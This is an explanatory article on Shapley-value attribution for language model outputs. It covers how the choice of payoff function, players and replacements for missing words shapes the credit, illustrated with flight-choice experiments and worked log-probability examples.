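# Shapley-value attribution for language model outputs: choosing the payoff function

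## How the Shapley value divides an answer among the parts of a prompt

Shapley-value attribution is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's output by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the input is a prompt and the output is text. The method gives each part of the prompt (a word, a sentence, a retrieved document, an instruction) a number for how much it contributed to the answer. These numbers can help someone find the document an answer is based on, or check whether a model that chose between two products was responding to their prices or to the wording of the question.

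The rule for dividing the credit comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how groups share what they produce together. To apply it, an analyst must supply a payoff function, which turns the model's behaviour on each partial version of the prompt into a single number. Generated text does not come with such a number, so researchers have proposed several payoff functions. Switching from one to another can greatly change how the credit is divided, even for the same model and answer.

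### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens. The most likely next token is "No", with a log probability of about −1.018, or a probability of 36%. Logs are convenient because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logs turn that product into a sum. A log probability is at most zero, which corresponds to a probability of 100%.

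To produce an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The pick is usually random, which is called sampling, and a token with a probability of 36% comes up about 36 times in a hundred. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers on different runs, even though the probabilities stay the same. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes the usual controls on sampling, including temperature, which rescales the probabilities before the pick.

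### The formula and its axioms

The parts of the prompt that can receive credit are the players. A coalition, written S, is a set of players that are present in the prompt while the others are absent. The payoff function v gives each coalition one number, v(S). When all the players are present, the coalition is N and the prompt is complete. The prompt with every player absent is the reference, and credit counts from its payoff, v(∅). A player's marginal contribution is the change in payoff when that player joins a coalition. (What counts as a player, and what stands in the place of an absent one, are choices that the analyst makes beforehand.)

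Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, uses a game of this kind to find out what drives a model's choice between two flights. The prompt gives a price and a travel time for each flight and ends with "Answer with a single letter, A or B." The players are 49 pieces of the prompt: words, prices, travel times, punctuation marks and line breaks. An underscore replaces an absent word. The payoff is the log-odds of answering "A" over "B" (the log of the ratio of their probabilities), relative to the reference.

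A player's marginal contribution depends on which other players are already there. A price on its own in a row of underscores means little, and the same price after the word "costs" means a good deal more. So there is no single contribution to report. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging the player's marginal contribution over every order in which the players could join. For n players, the value of player i is

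$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before player i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the fraction is the product of these two counts divided by n!, the total number of orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

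"At random" here means that every size of coalition carries the same total weight. With three players, the empty coalition and the coalition of both other players have a weight of 1/3 each, while the two coalitions of one player have 1/6 each. For a prompt of fifty words, the versions with nearly every word missing, which nobody would type, therefore count as much as the nearly complete ones.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a payoff that satisfies four axioms. One of these, efficiency, means that the players' values sum to v(N) − v(∅). This holds because each contribution is the payoff after a player joins minus the payoff before, so when the contributions are added along any single order from the reference to the complete prompt, the payoffs in between cancel. The cancellation requires every coalition to have one fixed payoff, which randomly sampled answers do not guarantee.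 Many textbook games set v(∅) to zero, but Naudot and colleagues point out that an empty prompt is still a valid input to a language model, and they subtract whatever payoff it has.

Symmetry means that two players receive equal values if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null player axiom assigns zero to a player that never changes the payoff. Additivity means that if v is the sum of two other payoff functions, each player's value under v is the sum of its values under those two. This is useful for text because the log probability of an answer is a sum over the answer's tokens, so an analyst can compute the credit for each output token separately and add the results. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) do this in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* to get credits for a whole output from a tool that explains one token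 at a time.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. That result is a large part of the method's appeal, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shapley value as the de facto standard for explaining complex models. But the proof takes v as given, so it settles how to divide v(N) − v(∅) but not how to choose v. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) judge that this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based work, and they trace much of the disagreement between explanations to it.

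### Removing one part at a time

Deleting a part of the prompt and seeing what happens is a much simpler way to find out what it does. The leave-one-out effect of player i is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the drop in payoff when that player is removed from the complete prompt. Computing this for all n players takes n + 1 payoffs, compared with 2ⁿ for exact Shapley values.

Leave-one-out effects do not generally sum to the total payoff. Naudot and colleagues give a counterexample with two players that produce a payoff of 1 together and 0 otherwise. Removing either player reduces the payoff to 0, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1, and the effects sum to 2 even though the total payoff is 1. The Shapley values are one half each. When parts of a prompt are redundant, the effects can instead sum to too little. If a prompt contains two documents and either one is enough for the right answer, removing one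 changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are zero, as if neither document contributed to the answer. The Shapley values are again one half each.

On real prompts, an item's leave-one-out effect can differ widely from its Shapley value. In Mohammadi's flight question, removing a single price or travel time from the complete prompt moves the answer several times as much as that item's Shapley value, because the Shapley value also averages in the item's effect on versions of the prompt with few other words. For one model, Meta's Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit, ignoring sign. The most influential piece of the prompt was the letter "B" in the answer instruction. The prices still matter to the prompt as written despite this small share, so Mohammadi reports the leave-one-out effect beside each Shapley value.

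### From class scores to text

Machine learning researchers first applied the Shapley value to models that output a number. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which writes a prediction as a base value (the average prediction when no input feature is known) plus one Shapley value per feature. Three earlier methods had also used the Shapley formula. Lundberg and Lee showed that these and several other popular explanation methods share this additive form, and that only Shapley values combine it with a short list of desirable properties. SHAP is straightforward to apply to a text classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, because the model assigns a probability to "positive" and the analyst can measure how that probability, or its log, changes as words are added or removed.

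A single next token can be treated the same way, since a language model is in effect a classifier with a very large number of classes. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts GPT-5's vocabulary at 200,000 tokens. Whole answers are harder to handle, because with that vocabulary there are about 6 × 10³¹ possible answers of just six tokens. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024), which explains answers drawn from long documents, stresses that nobody can compute a probability for every candidate, as one can with a short list of classes, and that the usual ways of generating text recover only a tiny part of the full distribution. Removing a sentence from the prompt also produces a different text, and subtracting one text from another has no obvious meaning.

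One way around this is to explain each output token separately. For eight input tokens and six output tokens, this produces a table of 48 numbers. The table is accurate enough, but the reader still has to work out what the answer as a whole depended on. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (2023) addresses the same problem in image captioning. It compares the meaning of the caption for the altered image with that of the original caption, and uses the distance between them as the payoff.

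Prompt-level work grew quickly in 2024. The first version of Mohammadi's paper appeared in March of that year. Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "scalarizer" for a function that maps output text to a real number, and tested several. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) treats the tokens of the prompt as the players and uses the similarity between answers as the payoff.

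Much of this work uses one of two families of payoff. Both start from the target answer, the one the model gave to the complete prompt. The log-probability payoff is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the target answer given only the partial prompt. The similarity payoff has the model generate a new answer from the partial prompt and scores how closely that answer resembles the target. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that explaining "the output" of a generative model involves several distinct questions, and that rescoring the original text and generating a new one belong to different questions. The two payoffs can give very different results, as a small example shows.

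### One answer, two divisions of credit

Suppose a prompt contains the fact "Maria was born in Lyon", the question "Where was Maria born?" and the instruction "Answer in one word". The model answers "Lyon", which is the target answer. The fact and the instruction are the two players. The question stays in every version of the prompt and receives no credit. The payoffs below are invented.

| Players present | Log-probability payoff | The same as a probability | Similarity payoff |
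|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −9 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Fact | −5 | 0.7% | 0.9 |
| Instruction | −6 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Both | −0.1 | 90% | 1.0 |

With the log-probability payoff, if the fact joins first, the payoff rises from −9 to −5, a marginal contribution of 4. If it joins after the instruction, the payoff rises from −6 to −0.1, a contribution of 5.9. Two players can join in only two orders, so the fact's Shapley value is (4 + 5.9) / 2 = 4.95. The instruction adds 3 when it joins first and 4.9 when it joins second, which averages to 3.95. The two values sum to 8.9, the total rise from −9 to −0.1, as efficiency requires, and the instruction receives 44% of the credit.

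(The leave-one-out effects are 5.9 and 4.9, which sum to 10.8. The excess of 1.9 is what the fact and the instruction achieve only in combination. Leave-one-out counts it in full for both players, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them half.)

With the similarity payoff and the same model and prompt, the fact adds 0.8 whether it joins first or second, and the instruction adds 0.1 either way. Because the order makes no difference, these amounts are the Shapley values. They sum to 0.9, and the instruction's share is 11%.

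The drop from 44% to 11% comes from how the two payoffs space the partial prompts. The fact alone covers 45% of the distance from the reference to the complete prompt under the log-probability payoff, and 89% under the similarity payoff. Both payoffs rank the prompts in the same order, with "neither" lowest, followed by the instruction alone, the fact alone, and both. Units cannot account for the drop, because multiplying a payoff by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change any player's share.

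Given the fact and no instruction, the model would most likely answer with a full sentence, "Maria was born in Lyon." This answer is correct, but the log-probability payoff depends on the exact string "Lyon", which has a probability of under 1% because the model usually opens with "Maria" or "She". Anything that makes a one-word answer more likely therefore earns credit. The instruction earns credit even without the fact, because it makes one-word answers common and "Lyon", as one of the possible words, becomes about twenty times as likely. The similarity payoff in this example depends on content. A full sentence about Lyon scores nearly as well as the word alone, so the instruction adds very little.

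The size of the instruction's share depends on the similarity measure. A measure that penalised the extra words, giving the full sentence 0.5 instead of the table's 0.9, would raise that share to a third. It is hard to call any of these shares the true one without knowing who is asking. For someone who wonders where the model got the city from, 11% is more relevant, while a programmer whose software fails on any answer longer than one word has good reason to prefer 44%.

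In *Text to Text Explanation*, part of the SHAP software library's documentation, a model summarises a news article about Welsh rugby in one sentence, which begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies". The documentation attributes the word "New" to parts of the article twice, with a different payoff function each time. One run uses the model's own log-odds. It gives the largest credit, 1.057 out of a total of 4.89, to a phrase about Davies succeeding the previous chairman after elections, which is a sensible reason to call him new. The other run uses only the text that the model generates and approximates the log-odds with a text-similarity model. It gives the same phrase 0.263 out of 3.19, less than it gives a passage about three players' moves to a Paris club, whose credit was close to zero under the model's own log-odds. This is one word of one summary, and the two runs group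 the text slightly differently, so the case is weak evidence of how large such shifts usually are.

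## Choosing the players and replacing missing words

A payoff is computed on a text, but a coalition only lists the players that are present. To compute v(S), the analyst first has to decide how to divide the prompt into players and what the model will read where a player is absent. Changing either decision will generally change the Shapley values, even if the model, prompt and payoff function stay the same.

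Choosing the players and replacing missing words can look trivial in a short sentence. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) uses a classifier that assigns companies to industries, and measures how "AI" and "lending" affect its output for "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace." Absent words are deleted, and all four versions of the sentence are ordinary English. The probability of the technology sector is 0.24 with neither word, 0.82 with only "AI", 0.05 with only "lending" and 0.56 with both. The Shapley values are therefore about 0.55 for "AI" and about −0.22 for "lending".

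Most prompts become harder to read when words are deleted. If "earnings" is removed from a sentence about a company's strong earnings this quarter, "strong" has nothing to describe. For that sentence, Chen and Guo write bland substitutes, such as "financial statement" for "earnings". A sentiment model's score rises from −0.04 for the bland version to 0.94 for the real one, and "strong" receives 0.95 of the credit. Every partial sentence stays readable, but somebody has to write the substitutes, and they change what the values measure. The 0.05 for "earnings" is its credit relative to "financial statement", which is different from the credit it would get relative to no word at all.

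Chen and Guo also have ChatGPT-5.2 score the risks that companies describe in their annual reports, and they consider two references for this task. The credits explain the risk score itself if the reference is an empty text, and the change in the score since last year if it is last year's text. Chen and Guo regard both as valid. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) makes the similar point that, for tabular data, a neutral reference rarely exists and different definitions of absence are not interchangeable.

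### Deletion, placeholders and random tokens

Deleting a token can spoil the grammar or, worse, change the meaning. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining predictions from table rows written as text, gives the example of "Age: 50", which becomes "Age: 0" when the token "5" is deleted. The method avoids this by treating the whole field, name and value together, as one player.

Deleting words also leaves no sign that anything is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify which parts of a document are missing, and marking each gap with the words "missing line" improved their performance by 41.9% on average. Those models are more than a year old, but the result suggests that deleting words and marking the gap produce quite different inputs, even when the same words are absent.

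A placeholder shows where a word was removed, but the model may respond to the placeholder itself. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, replace "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token chosen for each model. They claim that this removes the word's meaning without making the text unfamiliar, which seems optimistic. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, list mask tokens among the substitutes that often make an input unlike anything the model saw in training.

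Another option is to replace the missing words with other words. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes methods that draw replacements from a background distribution and average the results over many draws. The text is often nonsense if the draws ignore the words that are present. Taking those words into account makes the partial prompts read naturally, but a word can then receive credit for making its neighbours easy to guess. For example, if "$200" is present and the word before it is missing, a sensible guess is "costs", so "$200" would also receive some of the credit for "costs". Mohammadi adds that nobody can compute the required distribution of absent words for a prompt like the flight question.

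### How partial prompts become unfamiliar

Models rarely see text with half its words missing, so their output on such text may reflect how unusual it is more than the information it lost. Sridhar and colleagues call the resulting skew missingness bias. In their clearest example, a classifier that correctly finds a brain tumour in a scan switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the image, even though the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by how much the frequencies of the predicted classes change when parts of the inputs are removed.

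For text, they tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on medical exam questions, and either replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS" or dropped them. Across their images, texts and tables, changing the replacement reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others. The severity of the bias depended strongly on the fraction of the input missing.

The Shapley value gives every size of coalition the same total weight, so on average half of the other players are missing. This is a problem because removing many words can lower a model's accuracy much more than removing one. In *Double Trouble* (2021), deleting one token from a film review lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and deleting about half the words lowered it by 16.4.

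Some of that drop comes from lost information, and some from the replacement itself. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) separate the two effects by removing the same tokens in five different ways, so that any difference in accuracy must come from the replacement. Ordinary models were much more sensitive to some replacements than to others. They recommend training the model on incomplete texts first, but someone explaining an existing chatbot usually can't retrain it. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs with a small linear layer. This takes little computation, but it requires access to the output scores, and the credits then describe the corrected model.

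### The flight question

Mohammadi's flight question illustrates these choices in a complete study. Market researchers have begun to use language models in place of survey respondents, and Mohammadi examines how much a model's answer depends on the products. Changes unrelated to the products can affect the answer. When Mohammadi inserted four invisible characters after the question, Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531, making that flight its more likely choice.

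In the example, Flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours. Each price or travel time is one player, including its unit, because "5" and "hours" together express a single value. The punctuation mark after such a value is a separate player, and so is each line break. Every other word is a player, along with any attached punctuation. There are 49 players in total. Mohammadi prefers words to tokens because researchers can change words, and because different models split the same text into different tokens.

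An underscore replaces each absent word, but absent line breaks and separate punctuation marks disappear, because an underscore right after "$200" would run into the price. Mohammadi reads the log-odds of "A" over "B" directly from the model's probabilities, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Since 49 players form more than 500 trillion coalitions, Mohammadi estimates the Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the players, which takes up to 50,000 prompts.

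The prices and travel times receive 11.2% of Muse Glimmer's credit (95% interval 9.8% to 12.4%). The most influential piece is the "B." at the end of the instruction, with a value of −1.30, followed by the "B:" in the label of Flight B (−0.95) and the word "or" in the instruction (−0.72). Negative values mean a push toward "B".

The reference helps to explain this ranking. By efficiency, the 49 values sum to the payoff of the complete prompt minus that of the reference, which is about −3.4. The complete prompt has log-odds of −0.25, so the reference has log-odds of about 3.1. This means that when Muse Glimmer gets nothing but underscores, it answers "A" with a probability of about 96%. The Shapley values divide up the fall from 96% to 44%, so it is not very surprising that the two pieces containing the letter "B" get the most credit. With a reference that favored the other answer, the ranking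 could look different.

The low share doesn't mean that the models ignore prices. In ten of Mohammadi's sixteen versions of the flight question, one flight is better on one attribute and no worse on the other, and all four models chose the better flight every time, with a probability above 0.9. The share also depends on the number of players. If all 49 had values of equal size, the four prices and times would make up 8.2% of the total. Across the sixteen versions, the models' median shares ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Questions about hotels and smartphones gave similar results, with no median above 40.1%.

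### Three effects of the same word

Besides the Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect, Mohammadi reports each player's alone effect, the change in payoff when only that player is added to the reference. The alone effect is the player's marginal contribution when it joins first, and the leave-one-out effect is its marginal contribution when it joins last. The Shapley value averages its marginal contributions over every position. The table gives some results for Muse Glimmer, in log-odds toward "A".

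| Piece of the prompt | Shapley value | Alone effect | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (Flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (Flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." (instruction) | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |
| "the" (question) | −0.001 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

If the players did not interact, the three numbers in each row would be the same. "$200" has little effect when it is surrounded only by underscores, because there is no flight it could be the price of and no other price to compare it with. In the complete prompt, it is the price of the cheaper flight, and its effect is more than seven times as large. Its Shapley value of 0.19 is much closer to the alone effect because few coalitions contain all the words that make the price meaningful.

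For "$350", even the sign of the effect depends on which other words are present. On its own, it pushes the answer slightly toward "B". In the complete prompt, it is a reason to avoid Flight B, and removing it would lower the probability of "A" from 44% to about 15%. These effects nearly cancel in the average, leaving a Shapley value of −0.03 with a standard error of 0.02. Across the sixteen flight questions, Muse Glimmer's Shapley values and leave-one-out effects had the same sign for a median of only 70% of the words, excluding words for which either value was zero.

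A Shapley value near zero is therefore ambiguous. "The" and "$350" both have values near zero, although removing "the" changes nothing and removing "$350" changes a great deal. Mohammadi also gives an invented example with two players. Each adds 2 to the payoff when the other is absent and subtracts 2 when the other is present, so both have a Shapley value of exactly zero.

A small share of the credit can hide a large effect in the same way. Mohammadi put the sentence "You are a consumer." before the question for another model, Gemma 4 12B. The model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to 0.562, but the sentence received 1% of the credit. The share of the question's credit that went to the prices and travel times rose from 21.2% to 33.5%, so the sentence seems to have worked largely by changing how the model responded to the flights.

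### Other placeholders and scales

Mohammadi repeated the analysis on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B with other replacements to see how much the results depended on the underscore. The median share attributed to prices and travel times was 19.1% with underscores, 24.6% with deletion, and between 19.4% and 23.3% with five sets of random tokens. Changing the payoff's scale also made little difference, although it changes the spacing between the payoffs of the same partial prompts. The median was 16.4% with the probability of "A" as the payoff and 24.2% with its logarithm.

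So for this model, the finding that the prices and times hold a minority of the credit doesn't depend on using underscores. The values of individual words are much less stable. With deletion, only 556 of the 784 values (49 words in each of sixteen questions) kept the sign they had with underscores, and the median rank correlation between the two sets was 0.67. With random tokens, it was between 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the scale affected the rankings less, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Numerical noise may account for some of the sign changes, because Qwen's log-odds for an identical prompt can differ by up to 0.31 depending on how the software runs it. Still, a claim that a particular word pushed the answer toward "A" needs more support than results from a single placeholder.

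### Larger players

The choice of players affects the share far more. When Mohammadi grouped the 49 pieces into ten spans, keeping each price or travel time with the words around it, the median share on Qwen rose from 19.1% to 40.8%. It rose to 64.7% when the four prices and times were separate players and everything else was pooled into a fifth. The model, the sixteen complete prompts and the references stayed the same.

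Part of the rise occurs because the analyst now counts any credit for "costs" and the comma in the span "costs $200," as credit for the price. Grouping words into one player also lets opposite contributions cancel. If one word of the instruction has a value of 0.5 and another has −0.5, their absolute values add 1 to the total credit when they are separate players, but they may add nothing as one player.

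Grouping also changes how players share the effects they produce jointly. If a price changes the answer only when ten other words are all present, and all eleven are separate players, each gets one eleventh of the effect, or about 9%. If the analyst pools the ten words into one player, the price gets half. Pooling makes the ten words join all at once but doesn't change how they or the price affect the answer.

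In Mohammadi's data, the share rose on all sixteen questions under both groupings, but this does not always happen. Mohammadi constructs a three-player game in which pooling two players lowers the third's share from 40% to 37.5%. A share of credit therefore means little unless the list of players is reported with it.

Adding up word values after the analysis can give a different result from grouping the words beforehand. *More Than Words* (2021) describes two ways to score a sentence. One sums the Shapley values of its tokens, and the other makes each sentence a player and removes it as a unit. In the example of the price and ten words, the words' values sum to ten elevenths of the effect, but the words get half when grouped as a single player. *More Than Words* also notes that sentences form far fewer coalitions than tokens, so the same amount of computation can give more accurate estimates.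 For the flight question, exact values take 1,024 prompts with ten spans as players and 32 with five players.

Larger players make the most sense where the text already comes in units that a reader cares about. Chen and Guo treat each heading in the risk section of a company's annual report, together with all the text below it, as one player. In the 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, this turns about 20 pages into six players. ChatGPT gave the bank the maximum risk score of 10. Credit risks received 4.04 of that and market and liquidity risks 2.75, while the general risks that apply to almost any company received 0.22. A report without one of its sections is also much closer to normal text than a question without half its words. However, the result is less detailed and doesn't show which sentence about credit risk mattered.

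### Edits to a complete question

Mohammadi's second design, the edit game, avoids damaged prompts. Its players are changes to the flight question, such as writing "Option" for "Flight" or replacing a comma with a semicolon. A player is present when its edit is made and absent when the original wording is kept. The reference is the original question instead of a row of underscores, and every coalition is a complete question that a researcher could have asked. Ten players are wording or punctuation edits like these, and the eleventh changes the substance of the question by switching Flight A's price between $200 and $350. Eleven players form 2,048 coalitions, few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly.

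For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than all the edits together on three quarters of the questions. The comparison with a price is easier to interpret here than in the word game, because the edits and the price change are both made to an intact question and neither depends on how a model handles underscores.

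An edit's effect still depends on which other edits are present. Raising Flight A's price lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 3.25 when it was the only edit and by 2.50 when the other nine edits were already in place. Putting both flights on one line raised the log-odds by 0.38 as the only edit but lowered them by 0.38 as the last of the ten, which left it with a Shapley value of −0.08.

Mohammadi uses the same design to test a classic sales cue, the word "only" before the lower price. With the original wording, adding "only" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. But the ten edits can produce 1,024 wordings of the question. Adding "only" raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. Its Shapley value was 0.03. A researcher who tried a single wording could have reported a framing effect in either direction.

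The edit game also requires judgement, because someone must write the alternatives and decide that they mean the same. Mohammadi left out "would you choose" as a replacement for "do you prefer" because it arguably changes the question. The edit game cannot substitute for the word game, since a word can matter a great deal compared with an underscore but hardly at all compared with a synonym. When Mohammadi compared the credit of each edit with the total credit of the words it touches, the median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27, depending on the model.

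## The probability of the original answer as payoff

Once the analyst has chosen the players and their replacements, each coalition corresponds to a text that can be given to the model as a prompt. The log-probability payoff measures how likely the model is to respond to that prompt with the exact target answer. The model has to generate an answer only once, from the complete prompt, and nobody has to judge whether two answers are similar, but every credit refers to one exact string of tokens.

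### Scoring a fixed answer

Call the target answer y and its tokens y₁ to y_T. To find the payoff of a coalition S, the analyst gives the model the partial prompt x_S and reads off the probability that y₁ comes next. The analyst then appends y₁ to the text, even if the model would have preferred another token, and reads off the probability of y₂. This continues to the end of the answer. The procedure is known as teacher forcing, after a training method in which a model sees the correct earlier tokens instead of its own guesses. The payoff is the sum of the log probabilities:

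$$v(S) = \log p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the question is where Maria was born, the model answers "Lyon, France", and the only player is a sentence stating that she was born there. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Token of the answer | Probability with the fact | Probability without it | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
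| "Lyon" | 80% | 0.2% | 5.99 |
| "," | 90% | 70% | 0.25 |
| "France" | 95% | 97% | −0.02 |
| Whole answer | 68% | 0.14% | 6.22 |

Without the fact, the model would probably have named another city. We still compute the probability of the comma after "Lyon", and of "France" after "Lyon,", because those are the tokens in the target answer. The fact is the only player, so there is only one possible order, and the fact's Shapley value is 6.22.

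*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an implementation in Captum, Meta's open-source library of explanation methods. If the user doesn't supply a target answer, Captum has the model generate an answer of up to 25 tokens, taking the most likely token at each step. It then scores that answer under every partial prompt, as described above. The default payoff is the log probability, and the only built-in alternative is the plain probability. Users can supply an answer that the model did not give, for instance to find out which part of the prompt made the correct answer unlikely.

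Scoring involves no random draws. Apart from small numerical differences, a partial prompt always has the same payoff, which is what efficiency requires. (Chance can still affect which answer becomes the target, if the model sampled it.)

If the target includes the special token that ends a model's answer, the payoff is the probability of that complete answer. Otherwise, it is the probability of any answer that begins with the target, so "Lyon, France" would count toward the payoff for the target "Lyon".

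### Credit for single tokens

An analyst may prefer the mean log probability per token to the sum. For a single answer, taking the mean only divides every payoff, and therefore every Shapley value, by the answer's token count T, which is the same under every partial prompt. In the example, the fact's credit becomes 2.07 instead of 6.22. With more players, their shares of the total credit and their ranking would stay the same.

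Taking the mean over tokens matters when comparing answers, because long answers tend to have larger sums. But it can make an important effect look small. If a document raises the log probability of one name in a 200-token answer by 6, making the name about 400 times as likely, the document's mean credit is 0.03.

The sum has the advantage that, by additivity, credit for the whole answer splits exactly into credit for its tokens. If v_t(S) is the log probability of token t under coalition S, then

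$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_i(v_t)$$

An analyst can use the same model runs to make a table with a row for each player and a column for each token. Each row sums to the player's credit for the whole answer, and each column sums to the token's log probability under the complete prompt minus its log probability under the reference.

Miglani and colleagues give such a table for the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and the target "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The players are five details about Dave. When a detail is absent, another of the same kind replaces it, such as a different first name. Their table does not include the sums in the last column and the last row.

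| Player | "golfing" | "hiking" | "cooking" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dave" | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| "Palm Coast" | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| "FL" | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| "lawyer" | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| "His" | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| Sum | 3.13 | −1.76 | −1.30 | 0.07 |

Palm Coast made golf a good deal more likely and hiking less likely, but these effects nearly cancel, so its total credit over the three hobbies is only −0.07. Similarly, all five details together make golf roughly 23 times as likely as the replacement details do, yet their total credit for the three hobbies is close to zero. These totals are not the credit for the complete answer, because the table omits its other tokens, such as "playing" and the commas. Reporting only whole-answer credits will miss effects like these, and producing the table requires no extra model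 runs.

### What the credits add up to

By efficiency, the players' Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅). With the log-probability payoff, this is

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_\varnothing) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_\varnothing)}$$

where x is the complete prompt and x_∅ the reference. The players divide up the evidence that they jointly supply for that exact text, measured by how many times likelier they make it. In the first example with Maria, the fact and the instruction to answer in one word had a total credit of 8.9, because they made "Lyon" about 7,300 times as likely.

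The total credit can be tiny even when the answer is correct and the prompt states it outright. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with a probability of 90% on its own and 95% with an encyclopedia article in the prompt. The total is then 0.05, all of which goes to the article if it is the only player. This is a reasonable measure of what the article changed, but it is misleading for a reader who wants a source to cite. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) makes this distinction between text that influenced an answer and text that supports it.

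The total can also be negative. In another example from Miglani and colleagues, a model must label the film review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" as positive or negative. The players are four sample reviews with their labels, and the reference is the same prompt without samples. The credits for the answer "Positive" are −0.04, −0.28, −0.21 and −0.04, so the samples together reduced its probability by about 43%. Miglani and colleagues were surprised that all four samples lowered it. The largest reduction came from the only positive sample. A negative total means the model would have been more likely to give its answer without the players, and a percentage share of such a total is hard to interpret.

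### Paraphrases and formats

The log-probability payoff gives the same score to a partial prompt that leads the model to write "She was born in Lyon" and one that leads it to write "She was born in Oslo", if both make the exact target equally unlikely. It can also give players credit for their effect on wording alone, as it did for the instruction to answer in one word.

A short derivation shows how much of a player's credit is for wording. Let m be the event that the model's answer has the same meaning as the target. The target itself is one of the answers with that meaning, so its probability is the probability of m times the probability of this particular wording given m:

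$$\log p(y \mid x_S) = \log p(m \mid x_S) + \log p(y \mid m, x_S)$$

The payoff is thus the sum of a payoff for meaning and a payoff for wording. By additivity, every Shapley value splits in the same way.

In the first example with Maria, the target was "Lyon", and the log-probability payoff credited the fact with 4.95 and the one-word instruction with 3.95. To split this example, suppose the model names Lyon in some form with probability 95% when the fact is present and 0.3% when it is absent, whether or not the instruction is there.

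| Player | Credit for meaning | Credit for wording | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 5.76 | −0.81 | 4.95 |
| Instruction | 0 | 3.95 | 3.95 |

All of the instruction's credit is for wording. The fact's credit for wording is negative because, when the prompt includes the birthplace but no instruction about length, the model tends to write a full sentence, which makes it less likely to give the answer "Lyon" as a single word.

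The derivation also shows that paraphrases don't distort credit if the model divides its probability among equivalent wordings in the same proportions under every partial prompt. The wording payoff is then constant and adds nothing to any player's credit. Players that change these proportions do distort credit. Instructions about length, tone, language or format are meant to change them, and a document can change them too if the model copies its phrases.

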